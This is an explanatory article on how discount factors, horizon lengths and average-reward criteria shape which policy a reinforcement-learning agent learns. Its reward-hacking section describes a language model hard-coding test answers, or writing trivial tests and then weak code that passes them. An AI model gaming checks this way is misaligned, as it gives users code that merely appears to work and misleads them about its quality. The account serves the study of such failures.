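# Discount factor and horizon length as hidden parts of a reinforcement-learning objective

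## What a reinforcement-learning objective contains

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated robot body or a conversation. After each action, it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

Descriptions of a reinforcement-learning agent often cover only its reward function, the rule that turns events into numbers. But an agent collects many rewards over time, so its objective also needs a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one, and a horizon length, which sets how far ahead rewards are counted. Both settings help determine which behaviour training favours, so two agents with the same reward function can end up acting in opposite ways. The settings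 are usually kept in a configuration file, where they look like engineering details.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, as a robot in a maze does, the process is "partially observable". The agent acts according to a policy, written π, which gives each action a probability in each state, and training searches for a good policy.

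*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the Last Moment problem, which has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every step spent there gives a reward of −1.

### Return and value

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards scaled down:

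G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the immediate one counts. Even a mild discount favours the quicker route to a reward. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps over which reward still carries weight. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

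The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy: V_π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Because the return obeys G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, the best achievable value obeys a similar rule, the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ]

Many learning algorithms use this equation, which lets a reward at the end of a task influence actions near the beginning. The state just before the reward gains value, then the state before that, and so on, with the value multiplied by γ at each step back.

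Suppose the Last Moment problem runs for ten steps with γ = 1. An agent that jumps on the first step gets a reward of 1 and then nine penalties of −1, for a return of −8. An agent that never jumps gets 0. The best policy is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. To learn this policy, the agent needs to know how many steps remain, because state A otherwise looks the same on the first step and the last. Pardo and colleagues conclude that when the time limit is part of the task, the state should include the time remaining.

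### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An episodic task breaks naturally into separate runs, called episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A continuing task has no natural end and no reset. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, mention routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre. The distinction is not sharp, since they regard tasks with extremely long episodes as episodic in name only.

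In a continuing task, if one policy earns 1 per step forever and another earns 2, both totals are infinite, so the plain sum cannot show that the second is better. Comparing them requires a further rule. Discounting makes the totals finite. If no reward is larger than R, the discounted return cannot exceed R/(1−γ). A second rule compares average reward per step, which is 1 for the first policy and 2 for the second. A third compares running totals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onward, its expected total so far never falls below the other's. None of these rules follows from the reward function, so someone has to choose one.

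### Where a horizon enters

A preference about time can enter a training setup in at least five places, and the discount factor is the most visible. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as a survival probability, since discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1−γ chance of ending at the next step.

The length of an episode also matters, even without discounting, because the objective includes only rewards received up to the end of the episode. Some episodes end for reasons inside the task, such as when a player wins or a simulated walker falls over.

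Some episodes end because an engineer set a time limit. In two widely used physics simulators, PyBullet and MuJoCo, the default for walking and running tasks is 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists this limit among the design choices that shape the final policy, and adds that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe the time remaining. If the limit is there only to give the agent varied experience during training, the learning algorithm should treat the cut-off as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped.

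In their experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the behavior it learned depended on how the time limit was treated. When the limit counted as the true end of the task and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, and fell. When the limit counted only as an interruption, the robot trained on episodes of just 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

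A discount factor applies per step, so the horizon it sets in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts 10 times a second and two seconds for one that acts 50 times. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, point out that an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted as its steps shrink. They propose raising γ to the power of the step's length. The faster robot would then need a γ of about 0.998 to have the same ten-second horizon as the slower one.

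The last component is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of later reward that training credits to an action. Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards from the rest of the episode, while myopic optimisation credits it only with the immediate or near-term reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of cut-off from a discount in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a short-horizon training method. A discount smoothly reduces the influence of later rewards, whereas a cut-off can give nearby rewards a high weight while excluding all rewards past a certain point.

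These settings interact, and the one that gives the shortest horizon often has the most effect. A discount factor of 0.999 has an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, but if every episode stops after 50 steps, the discount barely matters.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of text and then commonly apply reinforcement learning. In the simplest form, the model gets a prompt, writes a response and receives a score. The score may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a single-step decision process with γ = 1. The whole response is one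 action, so there is no later reward to discount.

A model trained as an agent takes a series of turns in which it calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next, so its objective again covers future steps. Zhang and colleagues write this objective as a discounted sum over many steps, but actual setups vary. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives one reward when the interaction ends and applies no discount in its objective, while *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) has both a discount factor and a cap on the number of turns.

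The definition of a step is also a choice. *Turn-PPO* (2025) compares a formulation in which each token is a step with one in which each turn is a step. *Let It Flow* (2025) groups the tokens that jointly lead to one change in the environment and applies γ once per group. The choice matters more as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) observes that the consequences of a strategy an agent picks on its first turn may appear only many turns later.

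### Reward hacking

Reward functions are imperfect, and an agent can score well in ways its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues split it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are needed together because no single step is enough.

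One of their experiments allows both single-step and multi-step reward hacking. A language model receives a programming problem in plain English. On its first turn it writes test cases, and the reward depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they cover. On its second turn it writes the program, and the reward depends mainly on how many of those tests the program passes. The single-step hack takes place entirely on the second turn, when the model writes code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. In the multi-step hack, the model uses its first turn to write tests that are correct but trivial, then writes a poor program that passes them.

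The trivial tests earn no more reward than good ones on the first turn, because the reward does not depend on coverage. They increase the reward on the second turn by making the program easy to write. Training therefore reinforces the multi-step hack only if it credits the first turn with the second turn's reward, while it can reinforce the single-step hack under any horizon.

The distinction depends on how a step is defined. Farquhar and colleagues end a step where a reward arrives, or where the environment gives a response that could affect what the policy does next. If the model had written the tests and the program in one response for one combined score, the same trick would count as a single-step hack, and shortening the optimisation horizon would not prevent it.

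### Why the reward function is not enough

All this puts pressure on the habit of identifying an agent's objective with its reward function. The claim to examine is that a reward function alone does not fix which policy is best. The Last Moment problem already supplies a case. Its rewards never change, but with a limit of one step the best policy jumps immediately, and with a limit of ten it waits nine steps first. With no limit and no discount it never jumps, since any jump leads to endless penalties. With no limit and a discount, jumping at once returns 1 − γ/(1−γ), which beats staying only when γ is below one half. (At γ = 0.9 this comes to −8, the same as for the undiscounted ten-step version, as an effective horizon of ten would suggest.)

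A toy problem could be a freak. The more general argument comes from Bowling and colleagues, who start from preferences over whole histories of observations and actions and ask when a reward signal can represent them. They take the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and add a fifth, about how preferences between two histories change when the same event comes before both. Preferences that satisfy all five are exactly those with a utility of the form

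u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first event and h is everything after it. The discount may vary from event to event. If it is 1 everywhere, the result is total or average reward; a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount that keeps dropping to 0 can mark the ends of episodes. The preferences determine the discount along with the reward, so on this account a reward function without one is an incomplete statement of a goal.

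Researchers disagree about whether designers should specify the discount factor γ as part of the objective. For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues argue that designers should maximise average reward, which leaves γ as at most a tuning parameter inside the algorithm. Murphy treats γ as the designer's choice, "just like the design of the reward function". But Naik and colleagues are clear that changing γ in a common algorithm such as Q-learning, which acts on its own estimates of discounted return, "actually changes the problem being solved".

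## How discounting changes which policy is best

The weights in the discounted return, 1, γ, γ² and so on, add up to the effective horizon. Let S be their sum. The weights after the first are the same series multiplied by γ, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ).

The effective horizon is not a wall. A share γⁿ of the total weight lies beyond step n, and when n equals the effective horizon that share is still a little over a third. How quickly rewards fade depends heavily on γ:

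| γ | Effective horizon | Weight 10 steps away | Weight 100 steps away | Weight 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.000027 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away by about 8,500.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

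If γ is the probability of surviving each step, as in Murphy's reading, a run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that every policy has the same value in every state whether γ is treated as a discount factor or a survival probability. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is then the average number of steps a run lasts.

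This offers one principled way to choose γ. If a delivery robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and its simulator leaves breakdowns out, then γ = 0.99 puts the missing risk back. Where there is no such risk, an agent trained with γ = 0.99 acts as though there were. (Engineers also lower γ simply because it makes learning easier.)

### Two loops and one reward function

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two five-step loops, each of which returns it to the same state to choose again. The early loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and nothing afterwards. The late loop gives nothing for four steps and then a reward of 2 on the fifth.

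The first step's reward has weight 1 and the fifth step's has weight γ⁴. One trip round the early loop is therefore worth 1, and one trip round the late loop is worth 2γ⁴. Either way the agent is back at the start after five steps with the same future ahead of it, so the value V of the starting state obeys

V = max(1, 2γ⁴) + γ⁵V.

The future cancels out of the comparison. The late loop is better exactly when γ⁴ exceeds 1/2, which happens at a γ of about 0.841, or an effective horizon of 6.3 steps. Dividing the value of one trip by 1 − γ⁵ gives the value of repeating it forever:

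| γ | Early loop forever | Late loop forever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | early |
| 0.841 | 1.73 | 1.73 | tie |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | late |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | late |

The reward function is the same in every row. The agent with γ = 0.8 is right to choose the early loop, because that loop scores higher on the criterion the agent was given. The late loop earns twice as much per step, so it would be the better choice under average reward, whatever the value of γ.

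A larger late reward would have the same effect as a larger γ. If the late loop gave a reward of 2.5, an agent with γ = 0.8 would take it, because 2.5 × 0.8⁴ is about 1.02. So an observer who sees only which loop the agent takes can't tell whether the late reward is large or γ is large. This is a serious problem when trying to infer what someone wants from what they do.

### Why a constant discount keeps plans consistent

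An agent may make a plan now and reconsider it later, when the remaining rewards are closer. Under exponential discounting, the constant-γ kind described so far, each step that passes divides the weights on all the remaining rewards by γ. Because the factor is the same for every weight, the ranking of the remaining plans can't change.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that a one-step delay then halves the weight of an immediate reward but multiplies the weight of a reward nine steps away by 10/11.

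Fedus and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. After a year, the second choice becomes the first, so anyone with both preferences will change their mind. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, among discounts that depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a reversal.

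A reversal also makes it unclear which policy is best. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example where buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the step after that brings a benefit of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from home, which is better than staying there for 0. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

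The agent's behavior depends on how it treats its own future choices. A "resolute" agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent replans at every step without expecting to, so it pays the fee and then goes home, which is the worst outcome by its original standard. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. Under exponential discounting, all three behave alike. If joining is worthwhile from home, then −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) is positive, so −16 + 30γ, the value of exercising when already at the gym, must also be positive.

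Strotz's result allows other consistent discounts if the weights depend on dates instead of delays. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) counts any fixed sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum as time-consistent. One example is γ, γ², γ³, …, and another is power discounting, in which step t of the agent's life has weight t^−β for some β above 1. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) notes that under power discounting the agent's effective horizon grows with age. With β = 2, about half the remaining weight falls within the next 100 steps at step 100, and within the next 10,000 steps at step 10,000.

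### Where hyperbolic preferences could come from

Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically. One explanation, from a 1998 paper by Sozou, is that agents are unsure how likely they are to survive until a delayed reward arrives. If the risk per unit of time is a hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^−λt. An agent that knows λ should discount exponentially, with γ = e^−λ, but one that is unsure of λ should average e^−λt over its beliefs. When those beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt). The curve flattens because a run that has already lasted a long time probably has a low hazard rate, so a little more delay reduces the value of a reward only slightly.

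This makes the curve reasonable but does not justify the reversals. Surviving s steps is evidence that the hazard is low. If the agent updates its beliefs accordingly, its weight on a reward t steps further on becomes (1+ks)/(1+ks+kt), which is the rest of its original curve, rescaled, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. Reversals appear only when the agent restarts the curve from zero at every step. Moghimi and colleagues make a related criticism of the agent that Fedus and colleagues built, which is that its policy does not take account of how much time has passed, even though the best policy under hyperbolic discounting depends on it.

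The experiments by Fedus and colleagues give limited support for acting hyperbolically. In their Pathworld environment, the agent chooses one path. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, and each episode has a hidden risk of death per step. When the agent assumed the correct distribution for that risk, hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates with a single γ had errors of 0.566 or more. An agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path. When the agent assumed the wrong distribution, the errors were much closer, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic estimates and 0.266 for a single γ.

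The hyperbolic agent beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned with the same set of discount factors and chose its actions using ordinary exponential discounting did about as well, so the gain seems to have come from learning several horizons at once.

The shape of the discount can also change which plan is best at the outset. Moghimi and colleagues place six targets along the diagonal of a grid, with further targets taking longer to reach. An agent that maximises expected reward with γ = 0.8 heads for a target four moves away, where the reward is 70 or nothing with equal chance. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, it prefers a target two moves away, where the reward is 40 or nothing. Risk-averse agents do the opposite and choose a more distant target under hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic curve falls more steeply than the exponential one at first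 and more gently later, so it penalises short waits heavily and makes a safe, distant reward relatively attractive.

### What rational preferences require

Consistency over time is a reason to avoid hyperbolic discounting, but it doesn't by itself show that γ must be the same everywhere. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives the discount from seven axioms about preferences between "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there.

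Four of the axioms are versions of the standard ones for expected utility: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. The other three concern sequences of decisions. "Irrelevance of unrealizable actions" means the agent is indifferent between two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a given state. "Dynamic consistency" means the agent ranks its later plans the same way before and after it takes an action. "Horizon continuity" means that if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of the first policy as n grows, so the far future eventually stops mattering.

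Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Two utility functions that rank the same gambles in the same way can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π must have the form

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E U(s′, Π).

The constant R is a reward and the scale factor Γ is a discount. The argument does not require Γ to be the same for every state and action. Γ can even exceed 1 for some of them, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run.

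In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and jumping one step later is worth 70. From the high path, descending to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70, and starting one step later is worth 60.

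With γ = 0.9 throughout, fitting these numbers requires a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for each step on the middle path, so staying there forever is worth −20. Each step on the high path needs a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The model therefore ranks the high path below the middle one, the reverse of the original preference. No other fixed γ helps, because the high path is always worth 10 less. A discount that varies by path fits all the numbers. For instance, with a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 25 per step, the high path is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

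Bowling and colleagues keep their event-dependent discount between 0 and 1. Their fifth axiom requires that putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their values by that event's discount. They prove that without the upper limit of 1, the axiom amounts to requiring that a shared first event never reverses a preference.

Economists had earlier defended the upper limit of 1 by arguing that if an event had a discount above 1, repeating it indefinitely would make utility grow without bound. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen, such as a chess game in which the same opening move recurs forever, and that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences. The dispute affects how large a discount can be, but neither side's axioms require it to be constant.

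### Can one γ represent human preferences?

A single γ describes people's behavior poorly. The preference reversals are evidence of this, and Pitis also cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue which concluded that the discounted-utility model "has little empirical support". The cliff example shows that preferences can be orderly and still not fit a fixed γ.

The best defence of a fixed γ is that people's behaviour doesn't always match their goals. Someone who skips the gym, for example, may well still endorse the plan to go. Bowling and colleagues use this defence to answer the objection from human irrationality. Pitis also doesn't think the evidence about people settles how a rational agent should discount. The preference reversals are also open to interpretation. In the stranger's offer, they may reflect doubt that the promise will be kept, and Fedus and colleagues note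 that they might not appear at all if the choice were between $1 and $1.10.

Fixed discounting also has a mathematical defence. Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the same best policy as the original preferences and the same values under that policy. Adding information to the state can also help. In the cliff example, if the state also records how long the agent has been on its current path, rewards that vary with that time can reproduce all the values with γ = 0.9.

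But both repairs require the designer to know the preferences in detail before writing the reward function. Pitis's version also guarantees only that the best policy stays best. Training often produces a worse policy, and the substitute may rank the worse policies wrongly. A fixed γ therefore seems reasonable for a task with a clear measure of success, but doubtful as a general model of the trade-offs a person would endorse.

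### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. One use is to learn what people want without asking them to write it down. The method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. This model normally includes a discount factor.

In the two-loop example, suppose the early loop gives a reward of 1, the late loop gives an unknown reward X, and the agent takes the late loop. This choice shows only that Xγ⁴ is at least 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that X is at least 1.52, while one who assumes γ = 0.8 concludes that it is at least 2.44.

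Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the assumed γ is wrong, the standard behavioural models can't guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. They found this surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to work out afterwards which γ an agent used. They presumed that a γ close to the true one would still give optimal policies close to the true ones. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this isn't guaranteed.

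Moving reward between time steps can leave behaviour unchanged at one discount factor but change it at another. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a direct route that gives no reward or by a two-step detour that gives a reward of 1 on the first step. A second reward function adds 90 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 100 from the second. At γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the detour is still worth 1 and an algorithm that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish the two reward functions from observed behaviour. If the person it observed actually has γ = 0.99, the second function values the detour at 91 − 99 = −8 and wrongly implies that this person would take the direct route. Larger changes have the same effect when the discount factors are closer. For example, adding 1,800 and subtracting 2,000 makes the detour worth 1 at γ = 0.9 but −1 at γ = 0.901.

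Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. In any environment where actions make a difference, even the smallest error in γ means that the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. A wrong assumption about how noisily the agent chooses doesn't rule out a tighter guarantee in the standard noisy model. Published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, so the right γ is also hard to look up.

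These worst-case results show that a guarantee is missing, but they provide little evidence of how often inference goes wrong in practice. A reward of 1,801 followed by a penalty of 2,000 is a contrived explanation for a short detour, and an algorithm that favours simple reward functions might never produce it. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions could avoid the problem, but the true reward must then be among those that remain. They also note that if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, γ does not affect which policy is best, so a wrong γ need not matter.

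Knowing the person's discount doesn't fully solve the problem if the reward learned from them is given to an agent with a different discount. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data from a hyperbolic discounter is generally not enough to determine the best policy for an exponential one. In nearly every episodic environment, the ambiguity remains unless the two discounts at least give the same weight to a reward one step away. If the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the agent would need γ = 0.5.

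Pitis suggests inferring the discount along with the reward. One record of behaviour is unlikely to be enough to separate them, but choices across several environments can. Suppose an observer adjusts the early payment until the agent is indifferent between it and an unknown late payment X. If the early payment is 1 when X is four steps away and 0.59 when X is nine steps away, then γ⁵ = 0.59, so γ is about 0.9 and X is about 1.52. This assumes that the agent discounts exponentially. The observer can test that assumption with a third delay of fourteen steps, where the early payment should be about 0.35.

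## Average reward as the objective

Ranking policies by average reward gives immediate and distant rewards equal weight and needs no discount factor γ. Because a continuing task never ends, the effect of rewards from any fixed period at its start on the average shrinks to zero.

### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy π is its expected reward per step, in the limit as the number of steps n grows:

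g(π) = lim (1/n) E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n]

Counting by states instead of by steps gives the same number. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run. These shares form the policy's stationary distribution, which has the property that if the agent's current state follows it, the next state does too. Weighting each state's expected reward by its share of time gives

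g(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) r_π(s).

In the two-loop task, an agent that stays in one loop spends a fifth of its time at each of the loop's five steps. The early loop gives a reward of 1 at one step, for a gain of 0.2 per step, and the late loop gives a reward of 2 at one step, for a gain of 0.4.

Two policies with the same gain can still differ in what they collect before they settle down. If one agent walks for 50 unrewarded steps before joining the late loop and another starts in it, both have a gain of 0.4, but the first stays about 20 behind forever. The bias measures this difference. It is the expected total by which reward exceeds the gain, starting from state s:

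h(s) = E[ Σ_t (r_t − g) ]

When rewards cycle, as they do in the loops, the running sum does not converge, and h is the long-run average of that sum. At the choice point, the late loop has a bias of −0.8, because four steps without reward lie ahead, and the early loop has a bias of +0.4.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the link to discounting, which goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962:

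V_γ(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

At γ = 0.99, the first two terms give 0.4 × 100 − 0.8 = 39.2 for the late loop and 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 = 20.4 for the early one, which match the exact discounted values to two decimal places. At γ = 0.8, the effective horizon is only 5 steps. Relative to the early loop, the late loop's higher gain then adds about 1 to its value, but its worse bias subtracts 1.2, so the early loop has the higher value.

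The average-reward Bellman equation describes the best policy without any discount:

h(s) + g = max_a [ r(s, a) + E h(s′) ]

The equation can be read as subtracting g from the reward at every step. With g = 0.4, a five-step trip has 2 subtracted in total. The late loop's reward of 2 then nets to 0, and the early loop's reward of 1 nets to −1, so the agent should take the late loop. The equation determines the bias h only up to a constant, since adding 5 to every state's bias raises both sides by 5. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to set one state's bias to zero.

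### The argument that discounting gives no objective

The case that Naik and colleagues make for average reward runs as follows:

1. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a number.
2. The usual definition of discounted optimality in a continuing task has no such function. A policy counts as optimal if its value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state.
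3. This definition only partly orders the policies, because one policy may be ahead in some states and behind in others.
4. The gap does no harm when the agent has a separate table entry for each state. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in every state at once.
5. Large tasks need function approximation, such as a neural network, which can't represent every possible policy. The policy that is best everywhere is then usually out of reach, and there may be no best policy among those that remain.

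A small example shows how the last step can happen. Suppose a network is too small to distinguish state X from state Y, so it must act the same way in both. Action a pays 1 in X and nothing in Y. Action b pays nothing in X and 1.2 in Y. Whatever the agent does, a fair coin decides which of the two states comes next. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
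|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

Policy a is better from X and policy b is better from Y. Choosing at random between them doesn't help, because making a more likely raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y. Average reward gives each policy one number, and b's is higher.

The conflict in this example disappears once γ exceeds about 0.91, because b is then better from both states. More generally, if two policies have different gains that don't depend on the starting state, the one with the higher gain is better from every state once γ is close enough to 1, because the term g/(1−γ) dominates. The difficulty therefore comes from fixing γ, and it is worst when the effective horizon is short. Naik and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance how close to 1 γ must be, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

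### Weighting by start states

One reply to the argument is that a designer can average the discounted values over the agent's possible starting states. Each policy then gets a single score, so the policies are totally ordered for any γ.

Naik and colleagues reject start-state weighting because they think it gives too much weight to the beginning of a life that never ends, and the agent may never see its start states again. In the table above, if the agent always starts in X, start-state weighting favours policy a, whose discounted value there is 0.1 higher. The agent then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.6. It spends half of its later steps in Y, where the discounted value of b is 2.1 higher.

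This is a good reason to avoid start-state weighting in a task that never ends, but it doesn't show that discounting lacks an objective. The claim in the paper's title, that discounted reinforcement learning "is not an optimization problem", therefore holds for the state-by-state definition but not for every way of using γ. Start-state weighting is right for some tasks. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down on each step and a new one then starts from the same dock, most steps happen fairly soon after a start.

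Other fixed weights are possible. Solms weights all states equally in one of several measures for scoring discounted policies, because comparing simulated policies one state at a time can give conflicting rankings. Naik and colleagues accept that such an objective could be useful, but point out that someone must choose the weights and give them to the agent, as with the reward.

### Why γ cancels out, and why Q-learning still depends on it

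Weighting states by the time the agent spends in them has a surprising result. Start the agent in a state drawn from its own stationary distribution. Its state one step later has the same distribution, and so on forever, so its expected reward is g on every step. The discounted total is g + γg + γ²g + …, which is g/(1−γ). Therefore

(1−γ) Σ_s d_π(s) V_π(s) = g(π), for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1.

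In the early loop with γ = 0.9, the values at the five steps are 2.44, 1.60, 1.78, 1.98 and 2.20. Their average is 2.00, and a tenth of that is the gain, 0.2. Naik and colleagues note that the same cancellation occurs for any discount that depends only on the delay, as long as its weights have a finite sum. This excludes hyperbolic discounting, whose weights have an infinite sum.

An algorithm that maximised the left-hand side of the identity would maximise average reward, and γ would be only a tuning parameter. This does not hold for every discounted algorithm, because Q-learning instead picks the action with the highest value in the agent's current state.

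The two loops show the difference at γ = 0.8. At the choice point, the early loop is worth 1.49 and the late loop 1.22, so Q-learning settles on the early loop. Averaged over each loop's own states, however, the early loop is worth 1 and the late loop 2. The late loop's value is lowest at the choice point, where its reward is furthest away, and rises to 2.97 as the agent gets closer to the reward. Q-learning doesn't count these higher values because it compares the loops from a fixed current state, even though switching loops also changes which states the agent will occupy.

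### Finite losses count for nothing

Suppose a factory controller earns a reward of 0.40 per step. It could cause an accident with a reward of −1,000 and then return to earning 0.40 per step. After n steps, the accident has lowered its average reward by 1,000/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the two policies have equal gain. If the accident lets the controller earn 0.41 per step afterwards, the policy that causes the accident has the higher gain.

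A discounted agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse, because an extra 0.01 per step adds only 1 to its discounted return. It would need an effective horizon of more than 100,000 steps to accept. An undiscounted running total also passes break-even after about 100,000 steps, so the average-reward ranking is arithmetically correct. But that ranking never depends on the size of the loss. If the accident were scored at −1 billion, the ranking would stay the same, even though break-even would take 100 billion steps, or more than three centuries at ten steps a second.

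Solms describes algorithms that find the policies with the highest gain and then break ties by choosing the one with the best bias. A controller built this way avoids the accident if the accident would not raise its gain. But it still accepts any finite loss in exchange for any lasting increase in gain, and so does a Blackwell-optimal controller, which breaks ties more finely.

Designers sometimes put safety into a separate constraint instead of the reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) studies agents that must keep their long-run average cost below a limit. A single accident doesn't affect that average, however large its cost, because a one-time cost averages to zero over an unlimited number of steps. Recurring harms do affect both average reward and average cost. An accident that scores −1,000 and happens every 10,000 steps lowers the average reward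 by 0.1 per step, which far outweighs an extra 0.01 per step. Long-run averages therefore suit wear, delays and routine errors much better than a disaster that can happen only once.

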